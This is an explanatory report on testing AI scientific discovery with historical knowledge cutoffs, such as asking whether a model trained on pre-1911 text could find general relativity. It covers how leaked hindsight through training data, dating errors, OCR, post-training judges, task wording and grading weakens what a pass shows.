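# Testing AI discovery with historical knowledge cutoffs, and the problem of leaked hindsight

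## What is a temporal holdout test of discovery?

A temporal holdout test of discovery measures whether an AI system can do original science. The tester picks a past discovery, gives the system only what people knew before it, and checks whether the system reaches the same result. The word "holdout" comes from machine learning, where researchers hold back part of their data during training and use it only for scoring. Here they hold back everything after a chosen date. The method is attractive because the tester already has the right answer, which is rare in research. Its main weakness is that the people who build the system, word the task and mark the result also know the answer.

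The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation on 17 February 2026, the moderator asks him what would convince him that a machine had reached artificial general intelligence, which Hassabis defines as having every cognitive capability that humans have. He replies that he would look at "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and then see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis thought that the systems of the day could not do it and that a system which could was still a few years off. (The transcript has "1950" as the year of Einstein's theory, plainly a slip. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026),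 which reports the same proposal from an AI summit in New Delhi that week, has 1915.)

Hassabis has varied both the cutoff and the target. In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he suggested a cutoff of 1900 and two targets, special relativity (1905) and general relativity. In another interview, published by June 2026, he suggested a cutoff of 1901 and only special relativity as the target.

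These tests differ in how much the system has to discover, and even a small shift in the cutoff date can change that. Text up to 1911 already contains special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's 1908 reformulation of it as the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime, and Einstein's 1907 observation that a person in free fall feels no weight, which led to general relativity. A system with the 1911 cutoff would start with all of this and have to find the rest. A system with a 1900 cutoff would have to discover special relativity first, then build general relativity on its own version of it. The 1901 variant spans only four years, but they include Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper, whose equations are very close to those of special relativity.

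### Pretraining, post-training and the two dates

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the formula and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They try to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

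Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to predict text, so nobody has to enter facts one at a time. A model pretrained on the physics of 1900 would give "ether" a high probability after "light is a wave in the", because physicists of the time wrote sentences like that. Whatever else the model could do with that physics would come from the same adjustments.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore add post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After that the weights stay fixed, so new information can reach the model only through its input, such as a document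 the user pastes in or a page a search tool fetches.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text was meant to enter the model's training. The as-of date is the historical moment from which the system is supposed to reason. In Hassabis's test the two dates are the same, which requires training a model from scratch on only old text. This report calls such a model history-limited; other names are "vintage" and "historical". Several teams had built one by September 2026, according to Zhang's (2026) article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. A cheaper alternative is to instruct a modern model to reason like a physicist of 1911. Then the as-of date is 1911, but the cutoff may be 2025, and the training text includes more than a century of textbooks on general relativity.

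### From a remark to a procedure

Hassabis was answering a question on stage and gave no procedure for his idea. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), a two-page opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives one. The system's builders first hand over its architecture and training procedure. An expert committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles a dataset of all the knowledge available up to that point and nothing later. The system may train on this dataset and return to it during the test, and the testers must make sure that it has no source other than what the committee supplies. The testers then state the problem that scientists of the time could not solve.

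From here on, a team of experts acts as a research assistant. When the system requests an experimental result, the team supplies it if scientists of the period had the data or could have obtained it. If the experiment was impossible with the period's equipment, the team replies that it was not feasible. The system may then propose its own approach, and the team must arrange for someone to carry it out. The run ends when the system presents an answer as correct or reports that it has failed. To pass, the system must produce a solution that is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

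This test is much stricter than the version described on stage. The committee picks the breakthrough after the builders submit their design, so the builders cannot tailor it to relativity. With a research assistant, the model can also request measurements, as a physicist in 1905 could, instead of relying only on old books.

The wording of the problem can leak hindsight. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against an inadvertent "guiding hand", meaning drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial. Their own example suggests how hard this is to avoid. For special relativity, they would challenge the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. But time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was hardly an open puzzle in 1905. It followed from the theory, and nobody measured it directly until 1938, so an examiner who mentions it gives away part of the answer.

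Benrimoh and colleagues call their criterion clear and falsifiable because a system either reproduces the breakthrough or does not. That seems generous, since they leave to later discussion the limits on time and resources, the choice of experts and breakthroughs, how to decide whether a system has really reproduced a discovery, and how many challenges it must pass. They also concede that keeping later information out of the dataset would be a significant challenge.

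Benrimoh and colleagues also describe a prospective version, in which the system gets everything known today and has to produce a breakthrough that nobody has made. No one knows the answer when the system's output is fixed, so no one can leak it. The prospective test takes far more time and money, and they see success on the historical test as a sign of likely success on it. They also mention an intermediate case, in which an AI system with only introductory information arrived at a microbiology hypothesis that agreed with findings human researchers had made but not yet published.

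### Recent discoveries and vintage models

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complains that the standard exams for AI consist of hard questions with known, closed answers. He writes that he excelled at such exams himself but turned out to be a mediocre researcher. He thinks what matters in science is the readiness to question what one has learned. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

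In a postscript, Wolf suggests taking a recent discovery that a model should not know about yet, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and checking whether the model starts asking the right questions. This avoids the work of training a model on old text, because an existing model's cutoff should already exclude the discovery. It also means the tester scores the model's questions instead of its answer. He admits that the test would be difficult, given how much of human knowledge goes into training, and leaves the design open.

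In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a short talk, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans makes the broadest case for training on past text. He proposes models with cutoffs anywhere from 2019 back to 200 AD. He is partly interested in history and would like to converse with someone from 1700. His scientific reason is that people want to use language models for forecasting and invention and need a way to tell which methods work. Developers start with a raw model that imitates text, add search tools, step-by-step reasoning and further training, and then have to find out whether any of this has made it a better forecaster. Waiting to see whether its forecasts come true is slow, but a tester could spend an afternoon checking the forecasts of a model trained up to 2019 against what happened up to 2024.

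Evans is especially interested in the first year of the pandemic. The tester would give the 2019 model the evidence as it accumulated and see how well it predicted the following months, which human forecasters often got wrong. The as-of date is later than the knowledge cutoff because the model learns about early 2020 from its input rather than its training.

To test invention, Evans would train a model on text up to 1989 and see whether it could reinvent ideas that have since proved good, such as the web, quantum computing and behavioural economics. With a cutoff of 1600, Newton's laws, probability theory and evolution would all still be undiscovered. Evans also suggests a less demanding measure than pass or fail. Since a language model assigns a probability to any text, one can give it the physics literature from before special relativity and calculate the probability it assigns to Einstein's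 next paper, with or without hints. This gives a result even when the model could never have written the paper.

The main difficulty in training a vintage model is getting enough text. Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words, and that a state-of-the-art one might cost more than 200 million dollars to train. For early cutoff dates, he would add to the surviving text by having a weaker model, trained only on text from the period, write variations on it. He also describes a cheaper alternative, in which developers train a model on everything up to 2024 but label every document with its date, so that a user can ask for an answer as of a particular year. This model's cutoff is 2024, and its as-of date is whatever year the user requests. Evans does not count it as a true vintage model, because later knowledge may contaminate its answers for earlier years.

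### Solving, posing and forecasting

These proposals do not all measure the same ability. Benrimoh and colleagues' procedure mainly measures whether a system can solve a problem once somebody has posed it. There is now good evidence of that ability outside historical tests. In May 2026 AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years before. Zhang quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who regards the result as a real conceptual advance even though it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Wolf's 2025 remark that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is therefore out of date. His distinction between solving a problem and posing one still holds, because Erdős posed the problem that AI solved.

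Wolf and Hassabis both care about posing the problem. On the podcast, Hassabis contrasted finding a brilliant move in Go with inventing a game as deep as Go, and said he wanted to see the latter. General relativity shows how posing a problem differs from solving one. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and many looked for unseen matter near the Sun to explain it. Suppose an examiner gives a model the text available in 1911 and the instruction "find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and accounts for Mercury". The examiner has already posed the problem, so a correct answer shows only that the model can solve it. To measure posing, the instruction would have to be closer to "what is wrong with physics?", and most answers would be very hard to mark. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that the structure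 of language models prevents them from posing such problems at all, but this is disputed.

Forecasting what science will do next is a third ability, and the one that Evans's 2019 model would use. It can exist without the ability to make discoveries, and vice versa. Someone in 1900 could have predicted powered flight within ten years without being able to design an aeroplane, and a system might produce a good theory that no forecaster would have expected anyone to publish. Evans's calculation of how improbable Einstein's paper looks also concerns forecasting. A high probability would mean that the paper was a natural continuation of what physicists were writing, but it would not show that the model could have found the theory unaided.

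### The backtest

Hassabis and Evans both describe their idea as a backtest, a term from finance. An investor can test a new trading rule without risking money by applying it to old prices and adding up what it would have earned.

Suppose a share closes at 100, 102, 101, 103, 106 and 105 on six successive days, and a trading rule buys at the close of any day on which the price rose and sells at the next day's close. The rule buys on the second, fourth and fifth days, losing 1, gaining 3 and losing 1, for a total profit of 1. Now suppose the programmer misaligns the columns by one day, so that the rule buys on the day before each rise. It then buys on the first, third and fourth days and gains 2, 2 and 3. The backtest shows a profit of 7, but nobody could have followed this rule, because it depends on the next day's price. This error is called look-ahead bias in finance, and it can't be detected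 from the profit figure alone.

A historical test of discovery has the same form, with old documents in place of old prices and the discovery in place of the next day's close. But a trading rule is a line or two of arithmetic that anyone can inspect for the slip, whereas a language model is billions of weights adjusted on more text than any person could read. The general name for the trouble is leakage, or leaked hindsight: any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the system or shapes its task or its score. It can enter at five places:

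- the training text
- the post-training
- the wording of the task
- the grading
- the choice of which results to report

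## What would a pass or a failure show?

In the preprint of their proposal, Benrimoh and colleagues call an AI that could repeat humanity's most celebrated discoveries a strong signal of superintelligence. How strong depends on how often a system without that ability would pass anyway. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the relation:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

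The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model can make the kind of discovery being tested, divided by the probability of the same result if it can't.

### A pass

Suppose, for illustration, that before the run a tester thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the model can make such discoveries. If the answer hasn't leaked, a capable model would pass half the time, and an incapable one would pass 1% of the time by luck. If it has leaked, either kind of model would pass half the time, since it only has to repeat what it has absorbed.

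Suppose a capable model passes with probability 0.5, and an incapable one passes with probability 0.01 if the answer hasn't leaked. Without leakage, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so a pass raises the odds that the model is capable from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93%. If there is a 10% chance that the answer leaked, and a leak would let an incapable model pass with probability 0.5, its overall probability of passing is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 8.5, and the probability that a model that passes is capable drops to about 68%.

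| Chance of leakage | Incapable model passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is capable, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 34 | 89% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 8.5 | 68% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 20% |

In this example the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of leakage, however unlikely a lucky pass is. So if a tester can only reduce the chance of leakage to 10%, the ratio can be at most 10.

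Choosing a harder discovery makes this worse. Suppose a capable model would find the harder one only 10% of the time and an incapable model once in 10,000 tries. Without leakage, a pass would raise the probability that the model is capable to 99.6%. With a 10% chance of leakage, the capable model passes 14% of the time and the incapable one 5%, so a pass raises that probability only to 41%. This is lower than for the easier discovery, because a model can repeat a leaked answer just as easily when the discovery was hard.

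### A failure

In the original example, with no leakage, a capable model fails half the time and an incapable one 99% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 11%. A 10% chance of leakage changes this result only slightly, from 11.2% to 11.7%. The effect of a failure depends mainly on the test's statistical power, which here is the chance that a capable system passes. If the power were 95%, a failure would lower the probability from 20% to about 1%. If it were 5%, a failure would lower it only to about 19%.

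The relativity test probably has low power. Present history-limited models are small and weak, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to discovery. But even a very able system could fail. Lorentz, Planck and Poincaré were all alive in 1911, and none of them found general relativity. Einstein needed eight years from his first idea in 1907. As Zahavy recounts, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations by 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to recover from this mistake, so a test that ended in 1914 would have counted him as a failure.

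Nobody can directly measure the test's power, meaning the chance that a capable model would pass, because no model is known to be capable. A partial check would be to give the model Einstein's physical principles and ask it to derive the equations. If it can't, its failure on the full test is no evidence about whether it could have found the principles.

### What "could have found it" means

A program that prints random symbols would eventually print Einstein's field equations. So the claim that a model can discover general relativity has to mean roughly that it produces the theory at a reasonable rate, without hints and within a stated number of attempts, and picks it out from its own wrong answers. How impressive this is depends on how close scientists already were to the discovery.

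In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton, another sociologist, reported on 264 such cases in 1961 and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries look solitary only because other researchers dropped their work when they saw that someone had beaten them to it. The lists are somewhat generous, since people credited with the same discovery did not always find quite the same thing. Still, they suggest that many discoveries were within reach of several competent people once the groundwork had been done.

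General relativity, too, was nearly discovered by two people at once. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations as Einstein, who knew this and sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. Hilbert presented his theory on 20 November, and Einstein presented his final equations on 25 November. Historians still argue over how much Hilbert had by then, partly because a piece is missing from the surviving printer's proofs of his paper. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer and started from Einstein's principles. The last step was within reach by late 1915, but that is little evidence that the theory was within reach in 1911, when the principles were incomplete and nobody had connected gravity with curved spacetime.

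A discovery that several people made at about the same time is a good first test. A capable system should usually find it, so a failure is evidence that the system is not capable. But a pass shows only that the system can do what several people of the time could.

### Prediction and accommodation

A historical test relies on an answer that everyone already knows, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about how strongly known facts can support a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines the two terms by what was known when the theory was constructed. A theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified it by then, and accommodates it if somebody had. Predictivists hold that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

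Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists took the explanation as strong support for the theory. The philosopher John Worrall would say that support depends on whether the theorist tailored the theory to the fact, not on when the fact became known. Einstein's equations contain no number that he could have adjusted to fit Mercury. An astronomer could match the drift equally well by adding an unseen planet and choosing its mass and orbit to fit, but the match would give much less support to the idea that the planet exists.

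In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober gave a more statistical diagnosis, which was overfitting. A curve with six adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through six measurements, errors included, and then miss the seventh badly. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting.

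In a temporal holdout test, a system's reproduction of general relativity, for example, is used as evidence that it can make discoveries. If the builders tried different prompts and training recipes until general relativity came out, they fitted the system to that answer, and its success is a poor guide to whether it can make the next discovery. If they fixed the design before anyone chose the target, as Benrimoh and colleagues require, the discovery's age is not in itself a reason to reject the evidence. But builders can still use their knowledge of the answer unintentionally. Everyone who designs such a system learned relativity as settled physics, and that may be why they think geometry is good training for an AI physicist.

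### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, expects present language models to fail however good the test is. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A thinker gets from sense experience to axioms by an intuitive jump, deduces consequences from the axioms, and compares them with experience. Zahavy combines this with a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction comes up with a cause, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

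1. General relativity needed new axioms, above all the equivalence principle: within a small region, gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable.
2. Induction could not supply them, because there were almost no data that Newton's theory got wrong.
3. Deduction could not supply them either, because axioms are what it starts from.
4. Einstein reached them by abduction of a physical kind. He imagined what a person would feel while falling off a roof or standing in an accelerating elevator.
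5. Language models handle words without any bodily experience behind them, so they can't do this.

If the argument is sound, the tester should start from a probability much lower than 20%. Starting from 1%, a pass raises the probability to 34% if there is no chance of leakage, but only to 8% if there is a 10% chance. In the second case, a leaked answer would be by far the most likely explanation for the pass.

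Zahavy concedes that a modern model starting from Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, much as Hilbert was trying to do. He thinks it might also notice unaided that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also grants that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does in diagnosis. But he denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

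The theory may not have needed this particular jump. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. But this route was not available in 1911, when quantum field theory did not exist, and Feynman already knew which equations he had to reach.

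Zahavy is right that data were scarce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and the only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. He infers that a system driven by prediction error would have had nothing to correct. That inference seems to me the weakest step in his argument, because it confuses two kinds of error.

A language model learns to predict what physicists wrote, and its training includes no penalty for getting Mercury's orbit wrong. By 1911 physicists had written a great deal about the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and special relativity. The data also held a clue that didn't depend on an error in Newton's predictions. His theory gives no reason why inertial and gravitational mass should be equal, and Einstein, in a passage Zahavy quotes, called their equality an "uncommonly peculiar experimental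 law". Zahavy expects an AI would have blamed Mercury's drift on a hidden planet, but many astronomers did the same.

Balani and Panda dispute the role of the body, using Max Planck as their example. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. He reached this through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation, so he is a good example of a jump made without the body. Balani and Panda are wrong, however, to say that Planck had no dataset to compress. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin, and only afterwards found the energy units that would justify it. They think a model with fixed weights lacks any physical consequence for being wrong, so nothing forces it to give up a rule.

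Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a body is not the only way to reach a new hypothesis, because a good diagram can also make a hidden structure visible. In his example, a model looked at a figure from a theory of gravitational waves, proposed that the theory's central mathematical structure was the same as one astronomers use to map dark matter, and then verified this. Farmer acknowledges that one case can refute a universal "cannot" but shows nothing about reliability. The case is also a special kind of abduction, recognizing that two known things are the same. His criteria require that nobody supplied the connection in the prompt, but it may still have been in the model's training data.

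*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests one part of the jump, whether a model can drop its natural answer when that answer is wrong. Its puzzles are small mathematical structures with a piece missing. In the simplest, the model is given the two end sets of a three-set chain, each with one element, and has to fill in the middle set. The natural answer is another set with one element, but added requirements rule it out. The middle set may have at most three elements, and there must be an operation on it that moves at least one element, undoes itself when repeated and preserves the links to both ends. The only solution has one element that stays put and two that swap places, so the model has to invent two elements that appear nowhere in the data.

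Without the extra requirements, three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 runs. With the requirements, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162. Across all fourteen models, the natural answer came back only once in 13,300 attempts, but this overstates the success, because two of the open models abandoned it and then broke the rules almost every time. The result counts against Balani and Panda's idea that nothing can make a fixed model give up a rule, and counts less against Zahavy. Shi and colleagues supplied the requirements and the form of the answer, whereas nobody told Einstein that Newton's answer was excluded. They also note that an ordinary solver could pass. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) points out that there are still only weak measures of how a system arrives at a useful set of possible explanations in the first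 place.

The jump may not be a single ability. Gangloff (2026) argues this for mathematics in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. Alan Turing turned the routine of a human clerk into a mathematical object. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to classify abstract systems, and Évariste Galois invented a new kind of object to settle which equations have solutions of a certain form. Gangloff thinks that skill in one of these does not carry over to the others, and that AI has done best at finding examples of a kind that someone has already named. He offers his explanation as a conjecture. If he is right that the abilities are separate, a pass on general relativity would support a claim only about discoveries like general relativity, and a tester would need quite different targets to support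 a broader claim.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, do not address Zahavy, but they share his view that Einstein worked from principles rather than from data on Mercury. They disagree with him about the obstacle for AI. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, and cite open mathematical conjectures that AI has refuted, though as of July 2026 they knew of no AI discovery that had introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from, and training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field. Better training might teach models this judgement, whereas the gap Zahavy describes would remain however much text a model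 read.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest that if AI systems can rediscover old physics theories when the answer is withheld, but produce nothing comparable today, the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test. That conclusion would require tests with almost no leaked hindsight, because a system that had absorbed the old answers would also succeed on past discoveries and fail on new ones.

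## How does later knowledge enter a model trained only on old text?

Training a model from scratch on old text looks like the surest way to keep hindsight out. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, called it the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, similarly argue that their own model, trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, need not feign ignorance of the aeroplane because it "cannot know" about it.

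In practice, nobody can obtain purely old text. Model builders download scans of old paper that modern software has converted to text, and the dates come from modern catalogues. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from the TIMECAPSULE project still writes "Digitized by Google".

Luo and colleagues built their own history-limited model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (weights), a cutoff of 1913 and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Its cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Both teams looked for leaks and published the ones they found.

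### Wrong dates and later additions

Builders select documents by their catalogue date, which may be wrong or may not be the date the text was printed. Luo and colleagues took nearly 98% of their corpus from Institutional Books, a collection of digitized books from Harvard's library. For an ordinary book, the collection's main date is the year of printing. For a journal or a series of reports, it may be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed a filter set at 1913. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Act and give its year. The model also gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, an answer Luo and colleagues traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882.

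Dating every issue of a journal by the journal's first year is especially bad for a test of discovery, because scientists publish in journals. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* began in 1827, and in 1916 and 1917 it published Willem de Sitter's papers explaining general relativity to English-speaking astronomers. A filter with this error would date those papers to 1827.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, audited a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Among nearly 4,000 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, he found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which the date field had flagged. Another part of the corpus came from a library that sorts works by literary period, which doesn't show when a translation was made. After training his models, Kocur found 90 documents there that were certainly too late, including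 eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The 90 documents make up 0.04% of the corpus, or roughly a million words.

Even when a book's date is correct, it applies only to the original text. Publishers reprint old books with new introductions and footnotes, and Levine and colleagues list these among the ways later knowledge enters the training data. The additions are short, but they are often written to tell the reader what happened next. A 1960s introduction to an 1890 physics treatise might well explain which of its problems Einstein solved, and how.

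### Library marks and text recognition

Scanned pages also carry marks that libraries and scanning companies have added, such as ownership stamps, donor notes, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Luo and colleagues use rules to delete these, along with leftover web code, prices and publishers' addresses on title pages, and editors' credits. Most of this text would do no harm in a physics test because it teaches the model no physics, but if a model prints "Digitized by Google", the phrase proves that modern text got into the training data.

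Cleaning the training text can also remove evidence of later material. Kocur's software dropped lines with too few proper words, mainly tables and price lists. Those lines held 47% of all the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, and he searched for late dates only after this step.

Software has to turn scanned pages into text before a model can train on them. Older recognition programs work from the shapes of the letters and make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of such programs achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer programs are more accurate because they contain a language model, which fills in illegible text with likely words. But that language model learned from modern text, and Levine and colleagues found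 that these programs inserted modern facts into old documents. The team therefore accepted the noisier text for talkie and is developing its own recognition system for historical documents.

### Filtering by phrases

Levine and colleagues used a filter based on n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) to catch documents with wrong dates. Such a filter searches each document for sequences that are common after the cutoff and rare before it, and rejects the document if the evidence is strong enough. "World War II" would be strong evidence against a document supposedly from 1925, but "President Roosevelt" would not, because Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909.

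A good deal of later information got past the filter. When asked who was president in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues nevertheless call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". That description is reasonable for tests of modern computer programming, but not for questions about 1936.

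One weakness is that the filter accepts or rejects whole documents. A two-page modern introduction makes up half a percent of a 400-page book, so a few late phrases in it may not be enough to get the book rejected. A more serious weakness for tests of discovery is that a new idea doesn't need new words. A physicist of 1911 would have known every word in "Gravity is a curvature of space and time." Kocur says that later text gets through his filter if it avoids modern vocabulary and gives no dates.

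A stricter filter would remove genuine old text. The mathematician William Clifford suggested in the 1870s that matter might be nothing but curvature in space. A filter that rejected every mention of curved space would remove his writing on the subject, which belongs in the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff. Kocur had the same problem with names and dates. He could not use "Stalin" as a marker of later text because it occurs as a surname in newspapers of 1914. Years after the cutoff are also unreliable markers, because a loan agreement of 1908 might run until 1968.

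### The tokenizer

Later knowledge can enter through the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model sees it. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. If they do this on modern text, the vocabulary will contain modern words. A model with a 1913 cutoff might then have a single token for "television", which hints that such a thing exists.

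Luo and colleagues avoided using a modern tokenizer by building a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from their own historical corpus. This precaution took little effort, but a modern tokenizer would probably leak very little later knowledge. If "television" never occurs in the training text, the model can't learn what its token means or which words go with it.

### Post-training with modern models

Post-training requires thousands of example questions with good answers. The easy way to get them is to have a modern model write them, but then the history-limited model learns directly from modern text.

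Levine and colleagues began more carefully, taking their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They used modern models in the later stages. For the reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers to a wide range of prompts, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on a selection of its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

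A judge can leak later knowledge just by choosing between a model's answers. For example, if a model gives two explanations of Mercury's orbit, one with a hidden planet and one with a vague remark about geometry, a judge trained on Einstein's work may prefer the second. Each choice conveys at most one bit of information, but a training run can include many thousands of choices, and Einstein's field equations fit into a few hundred bits. Talkie's judge rated how well answers followed instructions, so it probably leaked mostly style. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. Levine and colleagues accept that a modern judge inevitably has some such effect, and hope to use their own historical models as judges later.

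Luo and colleagues went further and restricted which words the answers could use. Each answer in their training examples comes from a passage in a pre-1913 document. A program accepts the answer only if every word in it appears either in that passage or on a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", allowing for different word endings and scanning errors. Any number must also appear in the passage. If a passage calls light "a vibration of the ether" and never uses the word "wave", the program rejects an answer that calls light a wave.

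A modern model still ranked the candidate answers, and Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the best 1,000, which human reviewers then checked. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on these examples to write questions itself, and a modern model filtered the results down to 287,860 pairs. The word rule does not cover this selection. If a modern model happened to select passages that later science has confirmed, it would pass on hindsight even if those passages contained only period words.

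The human check is also less reliable than it sounds. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages written by a model were plausible for 1914, the experts agreed only 79% of the time, and often had to look things up first.

The word rule may also have made TypewriterLM less capable. Luo and colleagues compared its answers with those of GPT-1900, a model less than half the size whose builder had used freely written modern answers. A modern model acting as judge chose TypewriterLM's answers at most 46.5% of the time, though such a judge may just be biased toward modern prose.

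Later knowledge can also enter after training. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk either to talkie or to a modern model. They point out that the cutoff has to hold for the whole system people use. Prompts, search tools and safety software can all bring in later information, so they want researchers to list every component and test the assembled system.

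### Measuring surprise

Nobody can read all 54 billion tokens of training text, so builders test the finished model. One test measures the probability the model assigns to descriptions of dated events. If the model has learned nothing from after its cutoff, it should assign lower probabilities to events after that date than to earlier ones.

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They put each into a fixed sentence that asks what the model thinks of the event, and scored only the description and the year:

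bits per byte = −ln p(description and year) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the scored text, given the opening words of the sentence. Dividing −ln p by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the text's length in bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable. If −ln p is 50 for a text of 60 bytes, the surprise is 50 / (0.693 × 60), or about 1.2 bits per byte. Counting bytes instead of tokens lets testers compare models with different tokenizers.

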